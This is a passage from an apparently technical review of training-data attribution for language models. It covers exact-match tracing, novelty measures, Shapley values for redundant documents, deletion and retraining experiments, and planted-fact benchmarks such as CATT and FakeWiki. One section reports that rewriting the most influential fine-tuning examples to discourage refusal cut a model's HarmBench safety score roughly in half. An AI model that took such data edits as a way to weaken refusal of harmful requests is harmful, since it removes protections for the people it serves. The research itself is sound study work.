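An index that stores the training text in sorted order makes the first step fast, and the first three steps take about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. Users can check a statement by opening the pages that contain it. Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as causes of the output or as evidence for it. A page may repeat a sentence to deny it, and the search misses pages that make the same claim in other words. For the answer about bread, the system would find the food-science article only if it shared a phrase with the answer.

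*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports experiments on tracing code to its source after variable names and other names in it were changed. OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, did better than a competing method on pieces of 7 tokens. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was about 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point scale, because every changed name breaks the match. These experiments were preliminary, but a paraphrase that replaces a sentence's key words would break exact matches in the same way.

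### Outputs that resemble nothing in the training data

Researchers can also use a search by meaning to argue that an output has no source. In *Un-Attributability*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) call an output novel if the pretraining corpus contains nothing close to it in meaning. They studied SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data.

The program cuts the corpus into pieces of up to 512 tokens and uses an embedding model to turn each piece into a vector. For each output, it retrieves the 100 pieces with the closest vectors. A slower, more precise model, ColBERTv2, then scores how well sections of the output match sections of those pieces, and the program keeps the best score for each section of the output. It divides these scores by the number of tokens and then by the average score of comparable human-written text that is not in the corpus. If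 the median result is below 1, the output is less similar to the training data than the human text is, and counts as novel.

When the models wrote without a prompt, their text was closer to the training data than human text was at every length from 50 to 500 tokens, though the gap mostly shrank with length. When they continued a human document from its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM's text was about as novel as the human continuation, and SmolLM2's was slightly less novel. Correct answers to mathematics problems were close to the human baseline, while correct answers on TruthfulQA, a factual test, were usually more novel than the reference answers. Instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM2 produced more novel text than the base models, and the small versions produced more novel text than the large ones.

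The index covers only the pretraining corpus, so an answer that a model learned during instruction tuning can also look novel. This could explain part of the difference between instruction-tuned and base models.

The human baseline is also a problem because its text is new to the corpus but its ideas may not be. One TruthfulQA question asks what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system, which many web pages presumably say. Compared with this reference, a base model's answer that swallowing gum is not harmful was almost five times as similar to the training data, and an instruction-tuned model's warning that gum can block the digestive system was about half as similar. The paper counts both answers as correct, although they give nearly opposite advice. A score below the reference's doesn't rule out a training document that makes the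 same claim.

Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture causal influence. Their abstract nevertheless says that models "draw on" pretraining data over longer spans than earlier work reported, which implies that the models use the data. The experiments show only that the outputs resemble the data over those spans.

### AI-written research that repeats earlier work

People sometimes want the earlier statement, whether or not it influenced the model. If a researcher presents a method as new, other researchers expect her to credit anyone who published it first, even if she never read their paper.

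Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for uncredited earlier work in 50 AI-written research documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, all research proposals on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that earlier papers had used to showcase their systems. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that the method was largely assembled from two or three earlier papers.

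Experts rated 18 of the 50 documents 4 or 5 for overlap with earlier work, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap in 12 (24%). Five of the 12 were among the published examples. One of these proposed a "resonance graph" where an existing paper used a weighted adjacency matrix, and the rest of its method matched that paper's step by step.

The experts were told to assume plagiarism, which may have raised their scores, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources.

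Automatic checks did poorly, mainly because they could not find the source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When a language model was given both the original and the copy, it recognised the plagiarism in about 89% of cases. When it had to find the original through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers partly by meaning, found none of the 36 copies in the test. A single reworded paper is a fairly easy case, so these tools would probably do worse on a method assembled from several papers.

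The study shows that earlier statements of the ideas exist, but not how the ideas reached the proposals. The system that generated the 36 proposals first retrieves related papers and gives them to the model. If a proposal's method came from one of those papers, the paper was in the prompt, and even a perfect ranking of the training data might not include it. Gupta and Pruthi did not need to determine whether a method came from the prompt or the training data, because a missing citation is a fault in both cases.

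### Choosing which kind of source to look for

A reader checking a claim needs a document that supports it, so that she can judge the evidence. An influence score is not evidence that the claim is true. A researcher whose method reappears in a generated proposal also needs the document that states the method. A list of passages that made the model more likely to use the proposal's vocabulary would be of no use to her.

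A developer who wants to correct a model's error needs to find the documents that influenced it. Suppose a model gives the wrong dose for a drug. Deleting the only page that states the wrong dose may change nothing if the model infers it from pages about similar drugs. Those pages may be accurate, and a search for the wrong dose would not return them.

Finding a document that supports a claim does not show that the model used it, because the model could have learned the claim from another document, worked it out from other facts, or read it in the prompt. A document can also have a high influence score without containing the claim, as the podcast about comics illustrates.

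An investigator can first search for supporting documents and then measure their influence. Chang and colleagues did this by taking training steps on the labelled sentences, and the rise of 0.52% shows that documents stating a fact push the model towards it on average. But it does not show that the model originally learned the fact from them. Testing that would require retraining the model without those documents, and the model's answer might still not change if other documents contain the same idea.

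## Ideas carried by many documents or by none alone

Hundreds of pages in a training corpus may explain why bread goes stale in the fridge, including a food-science article, a baking blog and a school textbook. Retraining the model without the article would then probably not change its answer to that question. The model may still have learned something from the article, but it is hard to call the article the source.

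### Ten documents that teach one fact

Suppose n interchangeable documents state a fact, and each has an independent chance of 0.5 of teaching it to the model during training. The model misses the fact only if all n documents fail to teach it, so the probability that it knows the fact is

P(n) = 1 − 0.5ⁿ

Suppose each document containing an idea has an independent 50% chance of teaching it to a model. With ten such documents, the model learns the idea with probability 0.999. Deleting one lowers the probability to 0.998, while deleting all ten lowers it to zero. A study that deleted one document at a time would find ten effects that add up to only about 0.01, leaving 99% of the total effect unexplained.

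The Shapley value divides the whole 0.999 among the documents by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could be added. A document adds 0.5 if it comes first, 0.25 if second and 0.001 if tenth, and the average over the ten positions is 0.1.

All these figures are correct, because each is the probability of a different event in training:

| Question about one of the ten documents, or all of them | Measure | Probability |
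|---|---|---|
| Was this the only document that taught the fact? | Effect of deleting one | 0.001 |
| Did at least one of the ten teach it? | Effect of deleting all | 0.999 |
| Was this the first document to teach it, in a random order? | Shapley value | 0.1 |

For a publisher asking whether the model depended on its article, the relevant number is 0.001. For a developer who wants to remove the fact from the model, it is 0.999, and someone dividing a payment among the authors might choose 0.1.

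*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general result for a stricter case, in which any one example of a group is enough. Deleting a single example then has no effect, and each example's Shapley value is the group's value divided by the number of examples in the group. In a worked example in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only one data point had a non-zero deletion effect, and it was the only point in its cluster. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, because the other examples preserve what they share with it.

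Influence scores have the same weakness. Measuring changes in log-odds instead of probability can help, as it does for tokens the model predicts with confidence. If the model gave the right answer with probability of about 0.999, deleting one document would lower the log-odds from 6.93 to 6.24, and deleting another would lower them by about the same amount again. But if deleting one document changes nothing at all, no choice of scale helps.

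The Shapley value avoids these near-zero scores, but it depends on how many other documents state the fact. If ten articles stated a fact and a website added ninety reworded copies of one of them, each original article's share would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, even though the copied article would teach the fact just as well as before.

### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient on its own. The usual example is a firing squad in which ten soldiers shoot at once and every bullet is fatal. The prisoner would still have died if any one soldier had not fired. No soldier caused the death, then, if a shot counts as a cause only when the prisoner would have lived without it.

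One reply is that the squad as a whole caused the death, which corresponds to deleting all ten documents together. Another is that a shot is a cause if the death would have depended on it had the other soldiers not fired. By that standard each of the ten documents is a cause, but the standard does not determine how much credit each deserves.

A model reads its training documents in sequence, and once it has learned a fact, later documents that state it often have little further effect. Within one training run, there could therefore be a definite answer to which document the model learned the fact from, but the answer would change if the documents came in a different order. Learning is also gradual, so several documents may each have contributed part of the increase in the claim's probability.

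### More copies of an idea than of a phrase

Redundancy is a bigger problem for content than for wording, because many more documents can share an idea than a phrase. Suppose two documents contain an unusual phrase, ten others state an idea, and each document again has a 0.5 chance of teaching the model what it contains. Deleting one of the two lowers the chance that the model learns the phrase from 0.75 to 0.5. Deleting one of the ten lowers the chance that it learns the idea by 1/256 as much.

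A measurement that perfectly isolates the content of an answer can therefore give every document a score near zero. The low scores would not mean that the measurement had failed, but which documents rank first would depend on small differences and noise.

Removing duplicates from the corpus solves only part of the problem. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov and Meeus (2024) studied copyright traps, sequences that a rights holder inserts into a text so that a model's memory of them reveals that it trained on the text. They measured memorization with an attack that tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. The attack's AUC was 0.90 when the trap was repeated exactly and 0.87 when four tokens differed, so the altered copies reinforced one another almost as well as identical ones. They also found many such near-duplicates in the Pile, and showed that someone can choose the changes so that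 deduplication software is very unlikely to catch the copies.

These copies still share most of their words. Two articles that explain stale bread independently may share almost none, and only a method that compares meaning could group them. Researchers can plant reworded copies of an invented fact in the training data and measure how much harder each copy becomes to find as the number of copies grows.

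The simplest way to score an identified group as a unit is to add up its members' influence scores, but for the ten documents this gives about 0.01 instead of 0.999. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a correction for each pair of documents. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the corrected scores predicted the results of retraining without whole groups substantially better than earlier influence methods.

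Correcting for interactions between pairs would not be enough to estimate the combined effect of the ten documents. Deleting two lowers the probability by 0.003, which is 0.001 more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding 0.001 for each of the 45 pairs raises the estimate for the whole group from 0.01 to only 0.054. The rest of the group's effect comes from interactions among three or more documents.

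### Retraining without the statements of a fact

Researchers have deleted statements of real facts from training data and retrained models to see what knowledge remained. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took an English model with 572 million parameters and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, by having it choose in Persian between the right answer and four similar wrong ones.

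| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Everything | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

Deleting every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and Princeton, left about two-thirds of the improvement from Persian training. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model connected names that appeared in different sentences of the same document. Deleting every sentence that named the subject, with or without the object, left about a third.

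Some of that remaining third probably came from English. After the strictest deletion, the model chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it did not. An English document can therefore help teach a model something it later says in Persian, even though the two texts share no words or alphabet.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found the checkpoint at which models with 1 and 7 billion parameters first answered a factual question correctly, then went back to the batch of training data just before it. They replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer with unrelated ones and repeated that part of training. Accuracy fell, but it was still 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Learning stopped only when they replaced every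 document that mentioned the subject or the answer, which was 17% to 44% of the batch.

The intervention changed only one batch, so the models may have learned part of each fact from earlier batches. Nadkarni and colleagues also suggest that the models could have linked the two names through a chain of documents, none of which mentions both.

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered an entire corpus rather than single batches. For every fact their model had learned, they removed sentences that mentioned both names in the fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points, from 18.8%, for a model trained on a mixed corpus, and by 3.2 points, from 20.5%, for one trained on Wikipedia.

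These small drops are the net result of larger losses and gains. The filtered Wikipedia model lost 261 facts, about 40% of those the full model knew, but gained roughly 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of wrong answers that had competed with the right ones. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw, a model might correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. The researchers trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of the gains and losses may be random.

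None of these studies proves that a model can learn a fact from documents that do not mention it. Filters that match names miss some spellings and descriptions, and a model can guess that a person with a Persian name died in an Iranian city. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) warns that models do not usually learn facts in isolation, and that other facts can be enough for a correct answer or an educated guess. Still, deleting only the documents that state a claim is not a reliable way to make a model forget it.

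### Ideas that no document states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. They fine-tuned models on five tasks in which each example contained only indirect information about the fact. In one task, the examples gave distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then state that the unnamed city was Paris without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked when putting the examples in the prompt did not.

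The distances show how credit works when documents complement rather than repeat one another. One distance places the city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually determines which point is correct. If the corpus contains exactly three distances, deleting any one makes it impossible to locate the city, so each gets full credit and the three effects add up to three times the total. If the corpus contains ten, deleting any one changes nothing.

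With ten distances, each has a Shapley value of a tenth of the total, the same as each of the ten documents that stated a fact, even though any one of those documents was enough to learn the fact from and no single distance is enough to identify the city. An equal share therefore does not show whether a document states an idea or is only one of many clues to it. A search for supporting documents would return nothing, because no single distance names the city.

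These fine-tuning sets were full of clues to one hidden fact, which is unlikely in ordinary web text, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing more realistic tasks. A document can also affect whether a model makes a claim without providing any clue to it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models learn more from a source when other training data agrees with it. A document that confirms an encyclopedia's entry on Roman history could make a model more likely to learn what the same encyclopedia says about bread.

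Grammar allows a larger test of indirect learning, because a model can learn a rule from sentences that do not show the construction the rule applies to. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical patterns. They measured how strongly each model preferred a correct sentence to a nearly identical incorrect one, and used influence functions to rank the training sentences by their effect on this preference. From the sentences that did not show the pattern itself, they then took the 60,000 highest-ranked, about 2.5% of the corpus.

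In one pattern, "themselves" must agree with a subject that contains a relative clause, such as "patients who can sell some couch". The indirect evidence included "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the agreement but no relative clause.

Retraining without the 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 patterns in all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest, which shared the most vocabulary with the test sentences, lowered accuracy less. Removing the evidence for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

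This is good evidence that a large group of documents can teach something that none of them shows directly. However, the biggest drops were mostly for patterns that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand whether their filters had missed any direct examples, and they warn that influence scores may miss sentences whose effect appears only when the whole group is removed.

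### Rewriting a document instead of deleting it

If ten documents state the same fact, deleting one leaves nine from which the model can learn it. Changing that document to state the opposite would give the model conflicting evidence, which could have an effect even when deletion has none.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no known answer. In fine-tuning four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to select 2.5% of the training examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. The models declined more often when the answers were rewritten to decline, and less often when they were rewritten to answer anyway. Both effects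 were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

They found a similar contrast when they tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. On the HarmBench benchmark, where higher scores are safer, the original model scored 0.841. The score fell to 0.416 when they rewrote the most influential examples to discourage refusal, and to 0.631 when they rewrote random examples. Deleting the most influential examples barely changed the score, lowering it to 0.825. On another benchmark, however, rewriting random examples did nearly as much damage as rewriting influential ones.

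These results show that the selected examples were good places to insert a new lesson, but not that the original answers had taught the model its behaviour, because part of the effect comes from the new text. Luo and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that an influence score estimates the effect of a small change in an example's weight, and that rewriting the example should not be treated as a larger version of that change.

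A smaller edit could give better evidence of where an idea came from. To reduce gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues changed only the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. The models became less biased when deciding which person a pronoun referred to. Because the rest of each document stayed the same, the researchers could attribute the improvement to the pronouns rather than to the documents' subject or style. For the bread claim, a researcher could replace only the sentence about starch in each article that contains one.

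The replacement text itself also affects accuracy, though. Oji and colleagues tried replacing the sentences that named a subject with bland ones that kept the name but stated none of the tested facts. Accuracy fell to 28.0%, lower than when they deleted the original sentences. They suggest that the bland sentences weakened what the model had learned about the name in English, or that so much repetition harmed training.

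### Differences between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are usually random. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a run with the same starting parameters and order. They attribute this to how training distributes work across processors.

This variation can be much larger than the effect of one document. In the ten-document example, deleting a document changes the outcome in only one training run in 1,024. A researcher counting successes would need about 12,000 runs with the document and 12,000 without it to distinguish a success rate of 0.998 from one of 0.999, even if a difference of two standard errors were enough.

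Comparing training runs that share starting parameters and data order reduces some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test that used such runs to measure the effects of 50 training examples in a set of only 1,024 short texts. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models that were each missing one of the 50 examples. The test took 2,550 training runs, which would be impossible for a large language model.

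Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose treating the outcome of training as a probability distribution over models. A document's influence is the change in that distribution when the document is left out. They argue that the poor match between influence functions' predictions and the results of retraining without one example may come from noise in the retrained models rather than a fault in the method. They also show that common methods can closely approximate the distribution after a deletion.

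A training example can also affect how much a model's predictions vary between training runs more than it affects their average. In a small curve-fitting task, deleting one data point moved the average prediction the most, while deleting another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more. Without a particular document, a model's probability of making a claim might be 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the rest, and with the document it might be about 0.5 in every run. The average would be the same in both cases, so a measure of average influence would score the document at zero.

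A distribution describes what models tend to learn from a corpus. The user who asked about bread got an answer from a model produced by one training run, and may want to know what happened in that run. Even Ilyas and Engstrom's exact derivative for a single run would assign little credit to each of many interchangeable documents.

### The earliest source and the causal one

Someone who asks where an idea came from may want to know who had it first. Suppose a chemist discovered why cold bread goes stale and published her explanation in a journal. Textbooks repeated it, the food-science article took it from a textbook, and bloggers took it from the article. Her paper is the earliest source, but it has no influence score because it was never in the training data.

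If the chemist had never done her research, the textbooks, the article and the blogs might be different or might not exist, unless another chemist had made the same discovery. Training-data attribution doesn't measure this historical influence, because it changes only the corpus and leaves the rest of the world as it is.

The order of training doesn't show which document stated an idea first, because developers usually shuffle the corpus. A model could learn an idea from a blog post written last year before it trains on a 1950 textbook that contains the same idea. To find the earliest statement, an investigator has to search for documents that make the claim, including ones outside the corpus, and compare their dates. If the model inferred the idea from scattered clues, there may be no earlier statement, even though deleting enough of the clues would have prevented the model from learning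 it.

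## Tests that plant facts in training data under varied wording

In a real corpus, nobody can list every document that could have taught a model a claim. Some documents state it in unexpected words and others only hint at it, so it is hard to tell whether an attribution method has found the right ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a fact, adding documents that contain it to the training data, and checking whether the method ranks those documents first.

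Suppose a researcher invents a village called Quenby, whose ferry stopped running because the river silted up. She writes several documents that state this in different words, such as a council notice and a travel blog. She also writes decoys, which share wording with the question or the answer but do not state the fact. One decoy might explain that another village's ferry stopped running because its owner retired. She trains a model on these documents and then asks, in new wording, why nobody can cross the river at Quenby by boat. If the model gives the right reason, it almost certainly learned it from the documents that state the fact, so a good attribution method should rank those above the decoys.

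Varied wording also affects whether a model can use the facts it learns. In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. A model that had read each biography in only one wording could recite it but mostly could not answer questions about it. Training on several wordings let the model answer them. In 2025 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a dataset of invented events, described in several styles, with questions and answers about them. Akyürek and colleagues had already tested attribution with their 5,000 invented entities.

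These tests usually measure recall, the share of a fact's true sources that a method ranks near the top. If a fact has ten sources and a method ranks six of them in its top ten, recall is 0.6.

### Invented functions and sorting rules

BM25 beats gradient methods in some tests of this kind and loses to them in others. The tests differ in so many ways that the reason is unclear. Yu and colleagues therefore built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to vary the number of documents per fact, the number of facts or the decoys while holding the rest constant.

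In one of the two tasks, each fact is an invented function that returns the same value for every input. The researchers added the function's name and its value to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so neither can have appeared in its earlier training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. It was told not to use the phrase "the output of" or any input from 1 to 100, which the researchers reserved for the questions. Each question has the form "The output of f7(67) is" and a one-token answer, in this case v7.

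Each decoy is a single line about a different function, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7". It copies the question's template and ends in the right answer, but contains no information about f7. The researchers added one decoy for every real document.

In the other task, each fact is a rule for sorting objects. For example, a rule might send luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue, regardless of its other three properties. Each document about a rule words it differently but lists the same eight worked cases. The questions use a new noun, such as "valise" where the documents use "suitcase", and a new combination of properties. This task has no decoys because each rule has its own property words.

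Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 50 facts at a time, with up to 50 documents per fact. For every setting, they trained three copies that differed only in the order of the documents. The models learned the functions perfectly from five or more documents per fact when there were no decoys, and answered 78% to 99% of questions correctly when there were decoys. Accuracy on the sorting rules rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty.

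### Recall with more documents and with decoys

On the functions without decoys, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 with one document to a low of 0.37 with thirty, and was 0.45 with fifty. Most other gradient methods did badly at every size. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.02 at every size, because the number of sources grows in proportion to the size of the corpus.

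Some decline is expected when many documents share the credit for one fact, but the design adds two other possible causes. Yu and colleagues trained every model for about the same number of steps, so a model was trained on each document 200 times when each fact had one document, but only four times when each fact had fifty. TRAK's published settings also compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers, which may be too few to distinguish 2,500 documents. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers instead, recall with fifty documents per fact was 0.51.

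Decoys lowered recall more, reducing TRAK's to almost zero at every size and EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32 at any size.

BM25 found every source in both tasks, and its average recall with decoys was still 0.96. It did well because the benchmark varies the wording of the true documents but keeps the rare words they share with the questions. Only the true documents contain f7, while a decoy shares common words such as "output" with the question. The documents for a sorting rule differ from its questions in noun and phrasing but contain the same property words.

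### Why a one-line decoy outranks a real source

A decoy has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240. A document's score is usually an average over its tokens. Every token in a decoy matches the question's template or its answer, but only a few tokens in a real document are relevant to the question, so averaging dilutes their contribution.

Yu and colleagues saw the effect of length when they added up the token scores instead of averaging them. For EK-FAC with log-odds gradients for the documents, average recall with decoys rose from 0.18 to 0.99. In a natural corpus, however, adding the scores could favour long documents, as Chang and colleagues suspect happened with the podcast about comics.

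Another problem with TRAK is that it multiplies each document's score by an average of 1 − p. The models had nearly memorized the real documents, so their factor was only 0.007 to 0.009, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the decoys. The decoys' factor was about 20 to 30 times as large, and a decoy therefore ranked first for every question.

A decoy's high score may not always be an error. The line "The output of g7(12) is v7" teaches the model to produce v7 after a sentence of the same form, so it could make the right answer to the question about f7 more probable. Yu and colleagues count the line as a false source because it does not state the fact, so they are testing whether a text supports the answer rather than whether it influenced the model. The models were less accurate with the decoys than without them, which is some evidence that the decoys did not help. But this compares whole sets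 of decoys, and an individual decoy could still have had a positive influence.

### Log-odds and the ten highest-scoring tokens

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to use log-odds gradients for the training documents and to score each document by the average score of its ten highest-scoring tokens.

The two changes work best together. In one setting with decoys and fifty documents per fact, Grad-Dot, which multiplies the two gradients without using a Hessian, had a recall of 0.01. Using only the ten best tokens raised recall to 0.30, using log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and using both raised it to 1.00. The table shows average recall over different numbers of documents per fact, before and after the changes.

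| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK | 0.36 → 0.37 | 0.00 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across the three settings, methods with token scores gained from 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 (Grad-Dot). TRAK gained little because it compresses a whole document's gradient at once, so it has no token scores to choose from. TrackStar still ranked the decoys too high, perhaps because it scales every document's gradient to the same magnitude, which would favour short texts. Yu and colleagues have not checked this explanation.

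The remedy changes which tokens score highest. For one document about a sorting rule, the ordinary loss gave its highest scores to the names of the objects, and the document ranked 1,499th of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest scores went to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document ranked 12th. In the function task, the answer token was five to eleven times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as in the whole document.

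So the improved methods still depend on a word that the answer and its sources share. This isn't a problem when the fact is a single value, because every source has to contain it. But a source could support the claim that cold makes starch firm up without sharing any word with it. The food-science article might describe recrystallisation at low temperatures, and its most relevant tokens would match none in the chatbot's sentence.

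The remedy drops most of the tokens and changes the loss, which turns an influence score into a detector of relevant passages. Someone also has to choose how many tokens to keep. The best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions, and a real corpus has no known correct answers to guide the choice.

### Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

Yu and colleagues therefore also used retraining to test the remedy on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts. They took 50 facts that a small version of mT5 had learned in fine-tuning, removed 11,522 of about 1.56 million training examples, and retrained the model with eight random seeds. A larger fall in accuracy suggests that a method found examples that mattered.

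Removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points with its original score and by 40 with log-odds. The drop grew from 30 points to 44 for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for Grad-Dot. Keeping only the ten best tokens made little further difference. The removal test is good evidence for the log-odds change because it did not depend on an answer key or invented words.

The same experiment shows that labels marking which examples state a fact can be a poor guide to which examples affect accuracy on real facts. Removing every example that states one of the 50 facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points. Removing the examples chosen by BM25, which included 76% of the labelled ones, lowered it by 15 points. Removing those chosen by EK-FAC with log-odds lowered it the most, although they included only 27% of the labelled examples. Part of that drop was general damage, since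 accuracy also fell by 15 points on other facts of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces. Accuracy on facts of different kinds hardly changed.

### Invented encyclopedia articles

The fact that a function always returns v7 is very simple. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) uses longer texts. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places, events and ideas that do not exist. Three language models wrote the articles, and another removed those whose titles seemed to refer to something real.

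The researchers generated further versions of each article. Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording. "Retro-generated" documents hide the same facts in an article on an unrelated invented subject, for example in a footnote or a figure caption. The instructions for writing these documents required that a simple keyword search not find the hidden facts. "Anti-documents" keep the subject and most of the original wording, but a model has changed or deleted the facts that answer the test questions. A method that matches documents only by subject would rank an anti-document about as high as the real source.

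Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on this text. They then asked five short questions about each article, either plainly or in one of four altered forms. Role-play puts the question into a scene, noise surrounds it with filler, obfuscation swaps content words for unrelated ones, and indirect prompts only hint at the subject. Recall at 10 is the percentage of questions for which at least one valid source appears among the first ten documents.

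They compared three approaches. The first was ordinary search, using eleven versions of word-overlap and embedding methods. They chose the best version separately for each model and type of question.

The second, SteerFuse, combines an embedding search with a score computed from the model's activations. It represents each document by the average of the model's final-layer activations on it. Mixing a little of this vector into the activations that produce the answer would change the answer's log-probability by roughly the product of the vector and that log-probability's gradient. SteerFuse uses this product as the score, and approximates the gradient by summing the rows of the model's output matrix that correspond to the answer's tokens.

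The third, ScoringModel, is a small network that learns to match answers with their sources. Li and colleagues trained it on the questions about 80% of the articles, with the anti-documents among the wrong options, and tested it on the questions about the other 20%.

| Type of question | Best search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscation | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
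| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Activation evidence probably contributed very little to SteerFuse's five-point lead. Li and colleagues report that combining activations with text search scored only 2.0 points higher on average than the better of the two alone, and that about 96% of the gain from combining them came from the text search. The exception was obfuscated questions, where activations added about 7.5 points.

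The results for individual models also raise doubts about the search baseline. On plain questions, SteerFuse scored within about a point of its own embedding search component for five of the nine models, and 29 to 37 points above it for the other four. Averaged over all 45 combinations of model and question type, these four leads alone would give a gain of 3.0 points, more than the 2.0 that Li and colleagues report. The search inside SteerFuse must therefore have worked much better than the baseline of the same name, perhaps because SteerFuse splits long documents into chunks.

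The differences in ScoringModel's gain over search seem to come mainly from how well search did. Li and colleagues suggest instead that larger models carry more recoverable information about their sources, because the gains were largest for those models. But ScoringModel's own recall on plain questions was between 76.5 and 78.2 for every model. On disguised questions, its recall was higher for Qwen2.5-7B (46.6) than for Llama-2-7B (42.0), yet it gained only 9 points over search for Qwen and 19 for Llama, because search did worse on Llama's answers.

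The scoring rule makes FakeWiki easier than its design suggests. A method succeeds if it finds any valid version of the article, so it never has to find the documents with hidden facts. The rule also counts questions the model answered incorrectly, and a search that uses the question as well as the answer can still find the right article for those.

ScoringModel measures association between texts, not the effect of training. It learns which kinds of document go with which kinds of answer, so it might rank the same documents first if a person or an untrained model had written the answer. Comparing its rankings for identical answers from a model trained on the articles and a model not trained on them would show how much of its success depends on training. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence of support within the collection and not a definite claim about cause. They did not include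 influence functions in the comparison. ScoringModel also needs answers with known sources to learn from, which are available only because the researchers planted them.

### Taking sentences out of the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues removed text from a natural corpus instead of planting it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without every sentence that had a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence scores for those questions pointed to the removed sentences. This tests the scores on text that people wrote and on models trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

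The tests used four patterns of English grammar as well as facts. In one, "There are few cars" is correct but "There are all cars" is not. In another, "anymore" needs a negative, as in "I'm not playing anymore". For the largest model, removing the sentences with words like "anymore" lowered accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. For a pattern concerning the word order of questions, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5%.

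For each test question, they looked at the ten training sentences that favoured the right version most strongly over the wrong one. The share that had the property ranged widely:

| Property | Best influence method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
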